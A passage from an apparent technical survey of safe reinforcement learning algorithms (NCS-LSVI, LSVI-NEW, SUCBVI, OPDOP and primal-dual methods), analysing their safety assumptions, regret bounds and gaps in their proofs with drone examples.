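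With finitely many states, this lower bound isn't a serious problem by itself, because the error bound depends on the logarithm of the covering number, and the logarithm of a million is only about 14. With continuous states, a single state variable can make a finite cover impossible, because the same construction works for any number of states $s$ chosen from between $\tfrac12$ and 1, with $\tau = \tfrac13$ and $\gamma = 1/(2s)$.

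The example refutes the covering argument but doesn't show that low regret is impossible. Any small positive action gives information about $\gamma$, so the learner can still learn the costs safely and then jump across the gap.

### The Local Point Assumption

Roknilamouki and colleagues replace star-convexity with the Local Point Assumption, which consists of two conditions. The ball condition concerns actions close to the safe one. For some radius $r < \Delta/\sqrt{d}$, every point within distance $r$ of the safe feature vector must be the feature vector of some action, in every state. Only points on the hyperplane that contains all the feature vectors count. (The paper writes $\epsilon$ for $r$.)

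The margin condition requires that, for some $\iota < \Delta$, if an action's true cost is between $\tau - \iota$ and the limit $\tau$, its blends with the safe action are also available, down to the blend that costs $\tau - \iota$. Elsewhere, the actions can have gaps between them.

For example, suppose a drone can use throttle settings in $[0,\tfrac13]$ or $[\tfrac23,1]$, its safety cost is proportional to throttle, and the cost limit is 0.5. If full throttle has a cost of 0.6, the lowest setting above the gap has a cost of 0.4. Every safe setting above the gap can be turned down to that level, so the margin condition holds with $\iota = 0.1$. If full throttle has a cost of 0.7, the lowest setting above the gap has a cost of about 0.47, and $\iota$ can be at most about 0.03. If full throttle has a cost of 0.8, every setting above the gap is unsafe, and the condition holds with $\iota =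 0.1$.

### NCS-LSVI: exploring near the safe action first

The new algorithm, Non-Convex Safe Least Squares Value Iteration (NCS-LSVI), has two phases. In the first, which lasts $K'$ episodes, the learner picks actions at random from those whose feature vectors lie at distance exactly $r$ from the safe action's feature vector. The unknown cost vector has length at most $\sqrt{d}$, so the cost of such an action exceeds the safe action's cost by at most $r\sqrt{d} < \Delta$. All of these actions are therefore known to be safe before the learner collects any data.

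Random directions cover the hyperplane evenly. With high probability, the error in the estimated cost of any action is then at most

$$\frac{\beta_2\|x\|}{\sqrt{\lambda + K'r^2/(2d)}}$$

after the exploration phase. In the remaining episodes, the learner uses the same algorithm as in the star-convex case and keeps the data it has collected.

The exploration phase here is meant to keep the estimated safe set stable, whereas Safe-LUCB explored first to make sure that its estimated safe set would contain the best action. The phase is long enough to reduce the error in every estimated cost to $\iota/4$, at least for differences $x$ of length at most 1, so an action's pessimistic cost exceeds its true cost by at most $\iota/2$. Actions that cost at most $\tau - \iota$ therefore pass the pessimistic test by at least $\iota/2$, and a small change in the constraint can't exclude them. The other permitted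 actions cost between $\tau - \iota$ and $\tau$, and the margin condition provides the blends needed to compare $V_1$ and $V_3$.

This bounds how far $V_1$ can exceed $V_3$. Roknilamouki and colleagues say that similar steps give the reverse bound, but those steps leave a small gap. An action that passes the test for $V_3$ may have a true cost slightly above $\tau$, where the margin condition doesn't guarantee any blends. This looks easy to fix by using a slightly lower limit in the functions that make up the cover, so that every action that passes their test also passes the test for $V_1$.

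The theorem requires an exploration phase of length

$$K' \ge \max\Big\{ \frac{8d}{r^2}\log\frac{dH}{\delta},\;\; \frac{2d}{r^2}\Big(\frac{16\beta_2^2}{\iota^2} - \lambda\Big)\Big\}.$$

Since $\beta_2^2$ is of order $d$, the length of this phase is of order $d^2/(r^2\iota^2)$ up to logarithms. The assumption also requires $r < \Delta/\sqrt{d}$ and $\iota < \Delta$, so the length is at least of order $d^3/\Delta^4$. The paper's introduction gives the length as $1/(r^2\iota^2)$, which omits the factor of $d^2$.

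Even small problems need a lot of exploration. In a run of a million episodes, the learner must explore near the safe action for about 670,000 of them when $d = 2$, $H = 3$, $\Delta = 0.3$, $r = 0.2$, $\iota = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and the noise has scale 0.1.

The regret bound adds the cost of this phase to the bound for the star-convex case:

$$R_K = \tilde{O}\Big(K'H + \Big(\beta_1 H + \frac{\beta_2H^2}{\Delta}\Big)\sqrt{d(K-K')}\Big).$$

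(The theorem in the main text has an extra factor of $H$ in the last term, but the proof in the appendix works without it.) $K'$ grows only logarithmically with $K$, so the $\sqrt{K}$ term eventually dominates. But after a million episodes in the example, the exploration phase alone contributes about 2 million to the bound, while no algorithm can lose more than 3 million.

### How restrictive is the assumption?

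Roknilamouki and colleagues acknowledge that the Local Point Assumption isn't always weaker than star-convexity, but they consider it well suited to autonomous vehicles and robots. That seems optimistic, mainly because of the ball condition.

The ball condition requires that, in every state, the learner can adjust the features in all $d-1$ directions of the hyperplane. No finite set of actions allows this once $d$ is at least 2, so tabular problems are still excluded. The condition also fails if some features describe the current state, such as a car's position, because the choice of action can't change them. Four of the six features in the paper's driving simulation are of this kind, so the simulation doesn't satisfy the assumption as stated.

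The safe action's features also can't lie at the edge of the set of available features. Suppose the safe action is hovering, with features $(1,0)$, sprinting has features $(0,1)$, and the drone can choose any throttle setting in between. These features are star-convex around hovering, but the ball condition would require a throttle setting below zero. More generally, if every action is a blend of $d$ basic behaviours, the safe action has to include some of each, even the most dangerous one.

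The ball condition also conflicts with the assumption that the safe action has zero cost. Costs are linear, so if a small step away from the safe action raises the cost, the opposite step lowers it. If the safe action has zero cost and costs can't be negative, no step can change the cost, so every action in every state must have zero cost. The conflict disappears if costs are measured relative to the safe action and allowed to be negative. Even then, the known safe action can't be the lowest-cost action available, although that is the one an operator would most naturally choose.

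The margin condition is easy to satisfy in a single state but hard to satisfy across a continuous range of states. Suppose a car can either crawl or merge quickly, and the cost of the gentlest merge rises smoothly with the car's current speed. If that merge is safe at some speeds and unsafe at others, its cost is just below the limit at some speed. The car can't merge any more gently at that speed, so the margin condition fails. The margin condition therefore rules out jumps in value caused by changes in the state, while the exploration phase prevents those caused by poor cost estimates.

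The operator also has to know $r$ to choose the exploratory actions, and a lower bound on $\iota$ to decide when to stop. The value of $\iota$ depends on the costs the learner is supposed to discover.

In their slides, Roknilamouki and colleagues leave open whether the term in $1/(r^2\iota^2)$ is unavoidable and whether the Local Point Assumption can be relaxed. As of late 2026, neither question seems to have a published answer. The October 2026 paper by Zuo and colleagues covers tabular problems, which both star-convexity and the Local Point Assumption exclude. It requires only that some safe policy exists from the initial state. The learner doesn't need to know that policy, but it may exceed the limit while it learns.

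## What if a safe action can lead to a state with no safe action?

SLUCB-QVI and NCS-LSVI assume that every state has a known safe action. A learner can then check each step separately, because nothing it does now can leave it without a safe action later. This assumption fails in many real systems. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop has no safe action left, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

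The diagram below shows the end of a five-step drone flight. Every move has a cost of 0.1, and the limit is 0.5. At step 5, the only cost is that of the place the drone has reached.

```
step 3                  step 4                        step 5

mouth ---- climb ---->  ridge  ---- cruise -------->  field (cost 0.1)
  |
  +------- enter ---->  canyon ---- left or right ->  wall  (cost 1)
```

Entering the canyon at step 3 passes the cost test, and so do both moves inside it at step 4. But every route from the canyon ends at the wall, so a drone that enters can't avoid breaking the limit at step 5.

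Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, call states like the canyon "potentially unsafe" and find them by working backward. A state is potentially unsafe if it breaks the limit itself, or if each of its actions has some chance, however small, of leading to a potentially unsafe state. The canyon would still count if turning left led to the field 99% of the time, because a hard limit rules out every action that could end in a violation.

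Shi and colleagues designed the algorithm LSVI-NEW ("least-square value iteration by looking ahead and peeking backward") for such problems. Earlier work on unsafe states under hard limits had assumed that each action has only one possible next state.

### What the learner has to know

LSVI-NEW uses the linear mixture model, and the cost of a transition is linear in the same features as its probability:

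$$c_h(s,a,s') = \langle \gamma_h, \phi(s,a,s')\rangle .$$

The learner knows $\phi$ and the rewards, but not the mixture weights $\mu_h$ or the cost vector $\gamma_h$. It measures the cost of each transition with noise.

It starts with a known safe subgraph, which consists of the states that some safe policy can reach from the start and the actions the policy takes there. For the drone, this could be the route over the ridge. The learner also knows the exact cost $c_h^0$ of one transition in this subgraph at each step. This is a much weaker requirement than having a safe action in every state, and it allows for states like the canyon.

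The learner must also know which next states are possible after each action, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues argue that this requirement is unavoidable. A learner may crash if it wrongly believes an action can't lead to the wall. If it wrongly believes the action might lead there, it will never try it, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$ if that action is the best one.

Their argument is convincing, because data can show that an event is rare but not that it is impossible. After 1,000 flights without a crash, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a crash is below about 0.3% per flight. A probability just under that limit would still mean about 30 crashes, on average, in the next 10,000 flights.

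### Certifying states backward

Before each episode, LSVI-NEW computes a pessimistic cost $\tilde c_h(s,a,s')$ for every possible transition, using the same projection onto the known safe feature as SLUCB-QVI. It then works backward from the last step. An action $a$ is permitted in state $s$ at step $h$ if

$$\max_{s' \in \mathcal{S}_h(s,a)} \tilde c_h(s,a,s') \le \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{S}_h(s,a) \subseteq \mathcal{S}_{h+1}^{\text{safe}},$$

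where $\mathcal{S}_h(s,a)$ is the set of possible next states. The first condition keeps the present cost within the limit whatever happens. The second requires every possible next state to be certified already. The state $s$ is itself certified if it has at least one permitted action.

With accurate cost estimates, the drone certifies the field but not the wall at step 5. At step 4, it certifies the ridge but not the canyon, because both moves in the canyon meet the first condition but fail the second. Entering the canyon at step 3 therefore fails the second condition, so climbing is the only action left.

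The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-p$, LSVI-NEW never exceeds the limit. As with SLUCB-QVI, the proof needs only the confidence ellipsoids for costs. If these contain the true cost vectors, every permitted transition stays within the limit and leads to a state where the next permitted transition does the same.

The learner knows the exact cost of only one transition per step, so the other transitions in the known safe subgraph may fail the pessimistic test at first. The algorithm could then start an episode with no permitted action. An easy fix is to always permit the actions in the known safe subgraph.

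### Three extra bonuses

Looking ahead keeps the drone safe, but it also spreads pessimism from later states to earlier ones. Until the drone can certify that the field is safe, it can't certify the ridge, so it can't climb, even if the cost of climbing is known exactly. To try to offset this, LSVI-NEW adds three bonuses to the ordinary one for uncertain values.

Their sizes depend on a margin $m_h = \tau - c_h^0 - \Delta_\phi$. The margin includes $\Delta_\phi$ because a single action can have several possible next states, each with its own feature vector. $\Delta_\phi$ is the largest distance between two such vectors anywhere in the problem, multiplied by $L$, an upper bound on the lengths of $\mu_h$ and $\gamma_h$.

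Each bonus is a multiplier times the largest cost uncertainty in some set of transitions. Here $m_{\min}$ is the smallest margin from step $h$ onward, $\delta$ comes from a smoothness assumption, and $\kappa$ is meant to be small after an initial phase.

| Bonus | Multiplier | Transitions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | $4H/(\delta(m_h - \kappa))$ | those possible after action $a$ in state $s$ |
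| Future | $4H/(\delta(m_{\min} - \kappa))$ | all that could follow state $s$ |
| Past | $4H/m_1$ | those possible after the episode's first action |

The transition bonus serves the same purpose as the enlarged bonus in SLUCB-QVI, but it uses the most uncertain next state because the cost test must hold for every next state. The published multiplier also contains a ratio of future to present margins, which Shi and colleagues say encourages exploration when later steps have larger margins. That ratio cancels out, leaving the expression in the table.

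The future bonus deals with the uncertified ridge. It is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action the learner picks there. But it raises the state's value, which encourages the learner to take earlier actions that lead there.

The past bonus is harder to justify. After a different first action, the learner may spend the rest of the episode in states that the optimal policy never visits. The bonus is meant to keep the estimated values of those states high enough. But as written, it adds the same amount for every state and action, so it doesn't make any action look better than another. The formula also uses the first action of the episode before the backward pass has chosen it.

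### Two invariants instead of one

The regret proofs for LSVI-UCB and SLUCB-QVI rely on the claim that the estimated value is at least the optimal value in every state. That claim fails here if the optimal policy flies over the ridge and the learner hasn't certified the ridge, because LSVI-NEW then has no permitted action there and computes no value for it.

Shi and colleagues replace the claim with two others. Let $\mathcal{S}_h^*$ be the states that the optimal policy can reach at step $h$. Let $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}_h^k$ contain the states that the learner can reach in episode $k$, along with any certified states that have a permitted action whose features are close to the optimal ones. The two invariants are:

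1. If $s$ is in both sets, then $V_h^k(s) \ge V_h^*(s)$.
2. If $s$ is only in $\mathcal{S}_h^*$ and $\hat s$ is only in $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}_h^k$, then $V_h^k(\hat s) \ge V_h^*(s)$.

The first invariant is the usual claim, limited to states where it makes sense. The second requires the learner's estimated value of any state it reaches instead of the ridge to be at least the ridge's true value. Every episode starts in the same state $s_1$, which belongs to both sets at step 1, so the first invariant gives $V_1^k(s_1) \ge V_1^*(s_1)$, which is all the regret bound requires.

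The second invariant is a strong claim about two states that may have nothing in common, and its proof has a gap. The past bonus has to cover the learner's uncertainty about costs on the optimal route, but its size depends on the uncertainty about the learner's own first action. The proof assumes that the uncertainty about the first action is at least as large as the uncertainty about the optimal route. If the learner begins with the known safe transition, whose cost is known exactly, the past bonus is zero, however little the learner knows about the optimal route.

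### The regret theorem

As published, the theorem says that with high probability

$$R_K = \tilde{O}\Big(\frac{d^{3/2}H^3\sqrt{K}}{\Delta_c}\Big), \qquad \Delta_c = \tau - \max_h c_h^0 - \Delta_\phi .$$

A lower bound in the same paper also depends on $\Delta_c$. According to the preprint, the upper bound "tightly matches" the one for SLUCB-QVI, while the conference version has "nearly matches". The formulas are similar, but the two bounds apply to different models and measure regret against different optimal policies. The safety gap here is also smaller by $\Delta_\phi$.

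The last step of the proof adds up the bonuses over all episodes and bounds the sum with the elliptical potential lemma. That lemma covers only the feature vectors of transitions that happened. But the transition bonus uses the most uncertain possible next state, which the learner may almost never see.

For example, suppose an action leads to a rare next state with probability 0.001, and that state's feature vector has its own coordinate. With $\lambda = 1$, the width in that direction after $k$ episodes is about $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.001k}$. Over 10,000 episodes these widths add up to about 4,600, while the lemma would give about 430 for a single direction. The future bonus is worse, because it also covers actions the learner never takes. If nothing else provides information about such an action, its bonus never shrinks.

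The initial phase could help in principle. The learner spends its first $K'$ episodes, a number of order $\sqrt{K}$, inside the known safe subgraph, and the theorem assumes that this gives it information about every direction in feature space. That assumption fails if the subgraph is a single route, because the learner then sees the same feature vector at a given step in every episode. If the subgraph does cover all directions, every width after the initial phase is at most of order $1/\sqrt{K'}$, but the widths could still add up to order $K^{3/4}$ over the whole run, which is more than the theorem allows.

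The published proof therefore doesn't establish the $\sqrt{K}$ rate. The safety theorem is unaffected.

### Which problems satisfy the assumptions?

Even with a complete proof, the theorem would cover few of the problems that motivate it. The first obstacle is the size of $\Delta_\phi$. Since $L$ bounds the lengths of both $\mu_h$ and $\gamma_h$, $\Delta_\phi$ is at least the largest difference in cost between two possible next states of the same action, and at least the largest difference in their probabilities. If a gust blows the drone off course 10% of the time, the two outcomes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so $\Delta_\phi \ge 0.8$. With a known safe cost of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5, $\Delta_c \le -0.4$ and the bound is meaningless. The condition therefore excludes rare accidents, which a hard limit should prevent.

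The star-convexity assumption is also stricter than in SLUCB-QVI. For each action $a$ in a state $s$, mixing the features $\phi(s,a,s')$ with those of the known safe transition, using a separate weight for each next state $s'$, must give the feature vectors of another action in the same state. Because an action's transition probabilities must add up to one, the assumption holds for an action with several possible next states only if all of them are equally likely. For example, suppose an action has two possible next states with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the known safe transition has probability $p_0$. Replacing the second feature vector with the safe one gives a total of $0.7 + p_0$, so $p_0$ must be 0.3, but replacing the first gives $0.3 + p_0$, so $p_0$ must be 0.7.

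Shi and colleagues may have intended something weaker, such as blending with a safe action in the same state. That would give valid probabilities, but it wouldn't help meet the second condition for permitted actions. A drone that enters the canyon with probability 0.01 can still end up at the wall, so no blend that includes entering it is safe. In SLUCB-QVI, reducing a doubtful action's share always made the blend safer, but when the doubt is about where the action leads, the learner has to rule out the danger completely or avoid the action.

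The third assumption, that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, is meant to solve this problem. Under this assumption, if two safe state-action pairs at the same step have similar features, they have similar rewards and lead to similar features at later steps. The distance between the later features is at most $\delta$ times the distance between the present ones. Shi and colleagues scale the distances at every step so that the optimal transition and the known safe one are exactly 1 apart. Applying the assumption to these two pairs gives $1 \le \delta$, but the conference version requires $\delta < 1$, which is a contradiction whenever the optimal and safe routes differ at more than one step. The preprint removes the contradiction by allowing $\delta = 1$.

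Even with $\delta = 1$, the distance condition is hard to satisfy when transitions are random. If we compare a state-action pair with itself, the current distance is zero, so everything that can follow it must have the same features. The reward condition also divides by the optimal policy's reward at each step, so it is undefined when the drone earns no reward until it arrives.

### Does the covering argument come back?

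The gap that Roknilamouki and colleagues found in SLUCB-QVI does not affect LSVI-NEW. SLUCB-QVI needs a covering argument because it applies its newest value function to old data.

LSVI-NEW instead uses the value function from the time when the data came in. For episode $i$, the target is $V_{h+1}^i(s_{h+1}^i)$, and the learner fits it to

$$\phi_{V^i}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s,a,s')\,V_{h+1}^i(s') .$$

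The learner computes $V_{h+1}^i$ before episode $i$ begins, so it is fixed when the environment draws $s_{h+1}^i$. The error in the target therefore has mean zero, and the 2011 theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári applies directly, even though the estimated safe set changes between episodes. This works in a mixture model because the expected next value is $\langle \mu_h, \phi_V(s,a)\rangle$ for every function $V$, so data gathered with different value functions all help to estimate the same $d$ numbers. In a linear MDP, each new value function has its own weight vector, so old targets are of no direct use in estimating it.

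Shi and colleagues set the radius $\beta$ to order $dH$, as if they needed a covering argument, and use it for both costs and values. Without covering, a radius of order $H\sqrt{d}$ is enough for values and $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for costs. If the other gaps in the proof were closed, these smaller radii alone would reduce the term with $\Delta_c$ by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}\,H$.

### Do unsafe states require a mixture model?

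This advantage is a better reason to choose linear mixture MDPs than the one Shi and colleagues give, which is that linear MDPs make every state reachable. The diagram above is a counterexample to that claim, because with one-hot features it is a linear MDP in which a drone on the ridge can never reach the wall.

Their worry does apply to some linear MDPs. Suppose every action is a blend of $d$ basic behaviours, with some weight on each. Then all actions have the same possible next states, so if one behaviour can lead to the wall, every action is unsafe. But mixture models can have this problem too. If one of the drone operator's simulators adds Gaussian noise to the drone's position and has any weight in the true mixture, the drone could end up anywhere.

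Tabular problems fit both models. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (2019) represents them as mixture models with $d = S^2A$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and notes that neither model is a special case of the other. With 100 states and 4 actions, the mixture model needs 40,000 features, compared with 400 in a linear MDP. The possibility of unsafe states therefore doesn't determine which model to use. The regret theorem for LSVI-NEW excludes tabular problems with random transitions, because different one-hot vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and $L$ is at least 1, so $\Delta_\phi$ exceeds any possible limit.

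### When the possible next states are unknown

Dropping the requirement to know all possible next states means accepting some violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023), which studies learning without known safe actions, rules out states like the canyon by assuming that every state has at least one safe action, even if the learner doesn't know which.

Xiong and colleagues allow them in tabular problems where the cost depends only on the state. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, makes the same kind of backward pass as LSVI-NEW but is optimistic about safety. It uses low estimates of cost and assumes that an action can lead only to states it has already been seen to lead to. A drone using SUCBVI would enter the canyon, hit the wall, and then mark the canyon as potentially unsafe.

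Optimism about safety makes the regret proof much simpler. With high probability, every state that SUCBVI classifies as unsafe really is unsafe. The actions it permits then include every truly safe action, and its estimated value is at least the optimal value in every state. The proof needs no special invariants and no blends with a safe action.

At each of the $H$ steps, the learner can observe at most $S$ new next states for each state and action. It can therefore observe at most $S^2AH$ new transitions in total, and each adds at most $H$ to the total violation. With 100 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the limit is 200,000 new transitions, though most real problems have far fewer possible transitions.

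The October 2026 paper by Zuo and colleagues extends this approach to costs that depend on the action as well as the state. Their algorithm, SVAE, also estimates the safe subgraph from the next states it has observed. Zuo and colleagues point out that restricting the learner to a safe subgraph can make rewards easier to learn, because it may remove random branches. The hardest cases for SVAE are actions whose costs only slightly exceed the limit and actions that rarely lead to a state with no safe way out.

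## What can be guaranteed if some violation is allowed?

Tabular algorithms such as SUCBVI and SVAE start without a known safe choice, but they allow some violations. Many algorithms for episode-wise limits also break the limit while they learn, but they need neither a known safe policy nor star-convex features. Their guarantees therefore bound how fast the total violation grows.

### Putting a price on cost

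The standard tool is the Lagrangian, which subtracts the excess cost from the reward at a price $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_{r,1}^{\pi}(s_1) - \lambda\,\big(V_{c,1}^{\pi}(s_1) - b\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the problem is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. A primal-dual algorithm improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if the policy violates the constraint and lowers it otherwise.

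Suppose a drone makes one-step flights with an expected cost limit of $b = 0.5$. Climbing has reward 1 and cost 0.8, and gliding has reward 0.2 and cost 0.2. The best safe policy chooses each with probability 1/2, which gives an expected reward of 0.6 and an expected cost of 0.5. In the Lagrangian with multiplier $\lambda$, climbing has value $1 - 0.3\lambda$ and gliding has value $0.2 + 0.3\lambda$. The two are equal at $\lambda^* = 4/3$, with climbing better below that value and gliding better above it.

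Even the correct multiplier $\lambda^*$ doesn't determine what the drone should do, because at $\lambda^*$ every mixture of the two actions has the same value, including the unsafe policy that always climbs. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that, in general, optimising a fixed weighted sum usually doesn't solve the constrained problem.

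The Lagrange multiplier has to stay bounded, and most proofs ensure this by assuming Slater's condition: some policy $\bar\pi$ has an expected cost of at most $b - \xi$, with $\xi > 0$. The learner doesn't need $\bar\pi$ as an input, though many algorithms require the gap $\xi$. At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, no policy has a Lagrangian value above the optimal safe reward $V_r^*$. Applying this to $\bar\pi$ gives $V_r^{\bar\pi} + \lambda^*\xi \le V_r^*$, so $\lambda^* \le H/\xi$.

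### The first algorithm with linear structure

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, gave the first such guarantees with function approximation. Their algorithm, OPDOP, works in linear mixture MDPs whose rewards and costs are linear in a second feature map $\varphi(s,a)$. Written in terms of costs, each episode has three stages:

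1. The policy shifts probability towards actions that look good at the current price:
$$\pi_h^k(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_h^{k-1}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\alpha\big(Q_{r,h}^{k-1}(s,a) - \lambda_{k-1}Q_{c,h}^{k-1}(s,a)\big)\Big).$$
Here $\tilde\pi^{k-1}$ is the previous policy mixed with a $1/K$ share of uniformly random actions, so no action's probability gets stuck near zero.
2. The price moves by a small step $\eta = 1/\sqrt{K}$ times the estimated excess cost, and stays between 0 and $\chi = 2H/\xi$:
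$$\lambda_k = \min\Big\{\chi,\ \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_{k-1} + \eta\,(V_{c,1}^{k-1}(s_1) - b)\big\}\Big\}.$$
3. Least squares gives new estimates of $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ for the current policy. The bonus makes rewards look high and costs look *low*.

The third stage gives a low cost estimate to any action the drone has never tried, so the drone tries it. SLUCB-QVI does the opposite, giving untried actions high cost estimates. With the dual variable fixed at zero and no uniform mixing, OPDOP reduces to an optimistic policy-optimisation method for problems without constraints.

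The regret and violation bounds both come from one inequality. Squaring the price update and adding up over episodes shows that, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and $\chi$,

$$R_K + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_{c,1}^{\pi_k}(s_1) - b\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta H^2K}{2} + \text{learning errors}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ bounds the regret. To bound the violation, we set $\lambda = \chi$, but the regret could be very negative because unsafe policies can earn more than the best safe one. The Lagrangian limits this extra reward to at most $\lambda^*$ per unit of excess cost, on average. (Always climbing exceeds the limit by 0.3 and earns $0.4 = \tfrac43 \times 0.3$ more than the coin toss.) The left side is therefore at least $(\chi - \lambda^*)$ times the violation, which is at least $\chi/2$ times the violation because $\chi \ge 2\lambda^*$.

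Ding and colleagues bound both regret and *cancelling* violation by $\tilde O(dH^{2.5}\sqrt{T})$, which is $\tilde O(dH^3\sqrt{K})$ in terms of the number of episodes $K$.

This proof can control only the cancelling violation, because the inequality contains only the sum of the excess costs. Suppose the drone operator knows all rewards and costs, always picks the better action at the current price, and uses $\eta = 0.01$ for 10,000 flights. Each climb raises the price by 0.003, so the drone climbs for 445 flights before the price passes $4/3$. After that it alternates between gliding and climbing. The cancelling violation ends at about 133, but the hard violation is about 1,570 and keeps growing in proportion to $K$.

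### Why linear MDPs need a softmax

Like LSVI-NEW, OPDOP avoids the covering argument because it uses a mixture model, but it has to integrate over all possible next states. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2022) applies the primal-dual method to linear MDPs, where this integration is unnecessary but the covering argument is needed again.

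If LSVI-UCB is run on the combined estimate $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ with greedy actions, the separate reward and cost values can jump, even though the maximum of the combined estimate changes smoothly, as in LSVI-UCB. The learner needs the separate values because it has to compare the cost with the limit. At $\lambda = 4/3$, the drone's two actions have the same combined value. If $\lambda$ rises very slightly, the greedy choice switches from climbing to gliding. The combined value barely changes, but the reward value falls from 1 to 0.2 and the cost value from 0.8 to 0.2. A fine grid over the parameters therefore doesn't give a fine cover of the reward and cost value functions. A similar jump causes the gap in the regret proof for SLUCB-QVI.

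Ghosh and colleagues replace the greedy choice with a softmax policy:

$$\pi_h^k(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha(Q_{r,h}^k(s,a) - \lambda_k Q_{c,h}^k(s,a))\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\alpha(Q_{r,h}^k(s,a') - \lambda_k Q_{c,h}^k(s,a'))\big)}.$$

If two combined estimates differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the action probabilities differ by at most $2\alpha\varepsilon$ in total. The separate values then differ by at most about $2\alpha\varepsilon H$ plus the error in the separate estimates. The grid therefore has to be finer by a factor of order $\alpha H$, but the error bound depends only on the logarithm of the covering number.

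A large $\alpha$ needs a finer grid, and a small one makes the policy too random. Compared with the greedy choice, softmax loses at most $\log|\mathcal A|/\alpha$ in combined value at each step, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. Ghosh and colleagues set

$$\alpha = \frac{K\log|\mathcal A|}{2(1+\chi+H)},$$

so the total loss is at most $2H(1+\chi+H)$, however many episodes there are. With two actions, $H = 3$, $\xi = 0.3$ and $K = 10{,}000$, $\alpha$ is about 144 and the total loss is at most 144. The grid has to be finer by a factor of less than a thousand, whose logarithm is about 7.

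Regret and cancelling violation are both $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^3H^3T})$, or $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^3H^4K})$ in terms of the number of episodes $K$. This bound is smaller than OPDOP's by a factor of $H$ but larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$, so the two are nearly equal when $d = 10$ and $H = 3$. The gap $\xi$ adds only a term of order $H^2\sqrt K/\xi$ to the regret and has almost no effect on the violation bound.

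Softmax fixes the covering argument but doesn't stop the policies from alternating. With these settings of $\alpha$ and $\eta$ and 10,000 one-step flights, a drone with perfect knowledge ends up climbing with probability 83% in one episode and 17% in the next, so every second policy exceeds the limit by about 0.2.

### Why small price changes can't give zero violation

The Lagrange multiplier starts at zero, so the first policy ignores the constraint. In the 2022 algorithm, $\eta = \chi/(H\sqrt K)$ and the estimated excess over the limit is at most $H$, so the multiplier rises by at most $\chi/\sqrt K$ per episode. If its correct value is $\chi/2$, it takes at least $\sqrt K/2$ episodes to get there, or 50 when $K = 10{,}000$. The policy in each of those episodes can exceed the limit by a constant amount, so these episodes alone can make the total violation of order $\sqrt K$.

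Starting with a large Lagrange multiplier wouldn't help. The learner has no data at first, so optimism puts the estimated cost of every action near zero, and no finite multiplier deters the learner from an action whose estimated cost is zero. A larger step size $\eta$ would bring the multiplier to the right value sooner, but it would also increase the term $\eta H^2K/2$ in the main inequality, which grows linearly in $K$ when the step size is constant.

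Ghosh and colleagues reduce the cancelling violation to zero when $K$ is large enough. They aim for a slightly lower limit, $b - \zeta$, which raises the regret bound by a factor of $H$. The early policies still exceed $b$, and the slack of $\zeta$ per episode eventually offsets the excess only in the sum over episodes. Kitamura and colleagues guarantee zero violation in every episode, but they start from a known safe policy.

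### Searching for the price in every episode

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, bound hard violation by searching for a suitable price in every episode, instead of adjusting it once the episode is over. The idea is to raise $\lambda$ until the estimated cost of the resulting softmax policy meets the limit. If $\hat V_c^k$ is that estimate, then $\hat V_c^k \le b$ gives

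$$\big[V_{c,1}^{\pi_k}(s_1) - b\big]_+ \;\le\; \big[V_{c,1}^{\pi_k}(s_1) - \hat V_c^k\big]_+ .$$

A policy can now exceed the limit only by as much as the learner underestimates its cost. The bonus bounds this error in each episode separately, so the guarantee doesn't rely on episodes below the limit to offset those above it. Summing these errors as in the analysis of LSVI-UCB gives a hard violation of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ in terms of the number of episodes $K$, and the regret is of the same order.

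The search must not overshoot. If $\lambda$ is the chosen price, optimism about the combined value gives, apart from the small softmax loss,

$$\hat V_r^k \;\ge\; V_r^* - \lambda\,(b - \hat V_c^k),$$

where $\hat V_r^k$ is the policy's estimated reward. A policy whose estimated cost is far below the limit may therefore have given up a lot of reward. The learner needs a price at which the estimated cost is just below $b$, and with a nearly greedy softmax the cost can change very quickly as the price changes.

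The search takes so much computation because a small change in the dual variable can grow at each step of the backward pass. Suppose the dual variable changes by a tiny amount $\omega$. At the last step, the action probabilities and the values of reward and cost change by up to order $\alpha\omega$. These values enter the estimates one step earlier, where the softmax can multiply the change by $\alpha$ again. After $H$ steps, the worst-case change is of order $\alpha^H\omega$, ignoring other factors. Since $\alpha$ is of order $K$, the learner may have to try values of the dual variable about $K^{-H}$ apart, or on the order of $K^H$ candidates. With $K = 10{,}000$ and $H = 3$, that is $10^{12}$ candidates, each with its own backward pass, before one three-step flight.

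According to Yu and colleagues, the 2024 algorithm achieves regret and hard violation of order $\sqrt K$ without Slater's condition, but is computationally inefficient. It is best read as a proof that hard violation of order $\sqrt K$ is achievable in linear MDPs if computation time is ignored.

### LSVI-AE: aggressive exploration under step-wise limits

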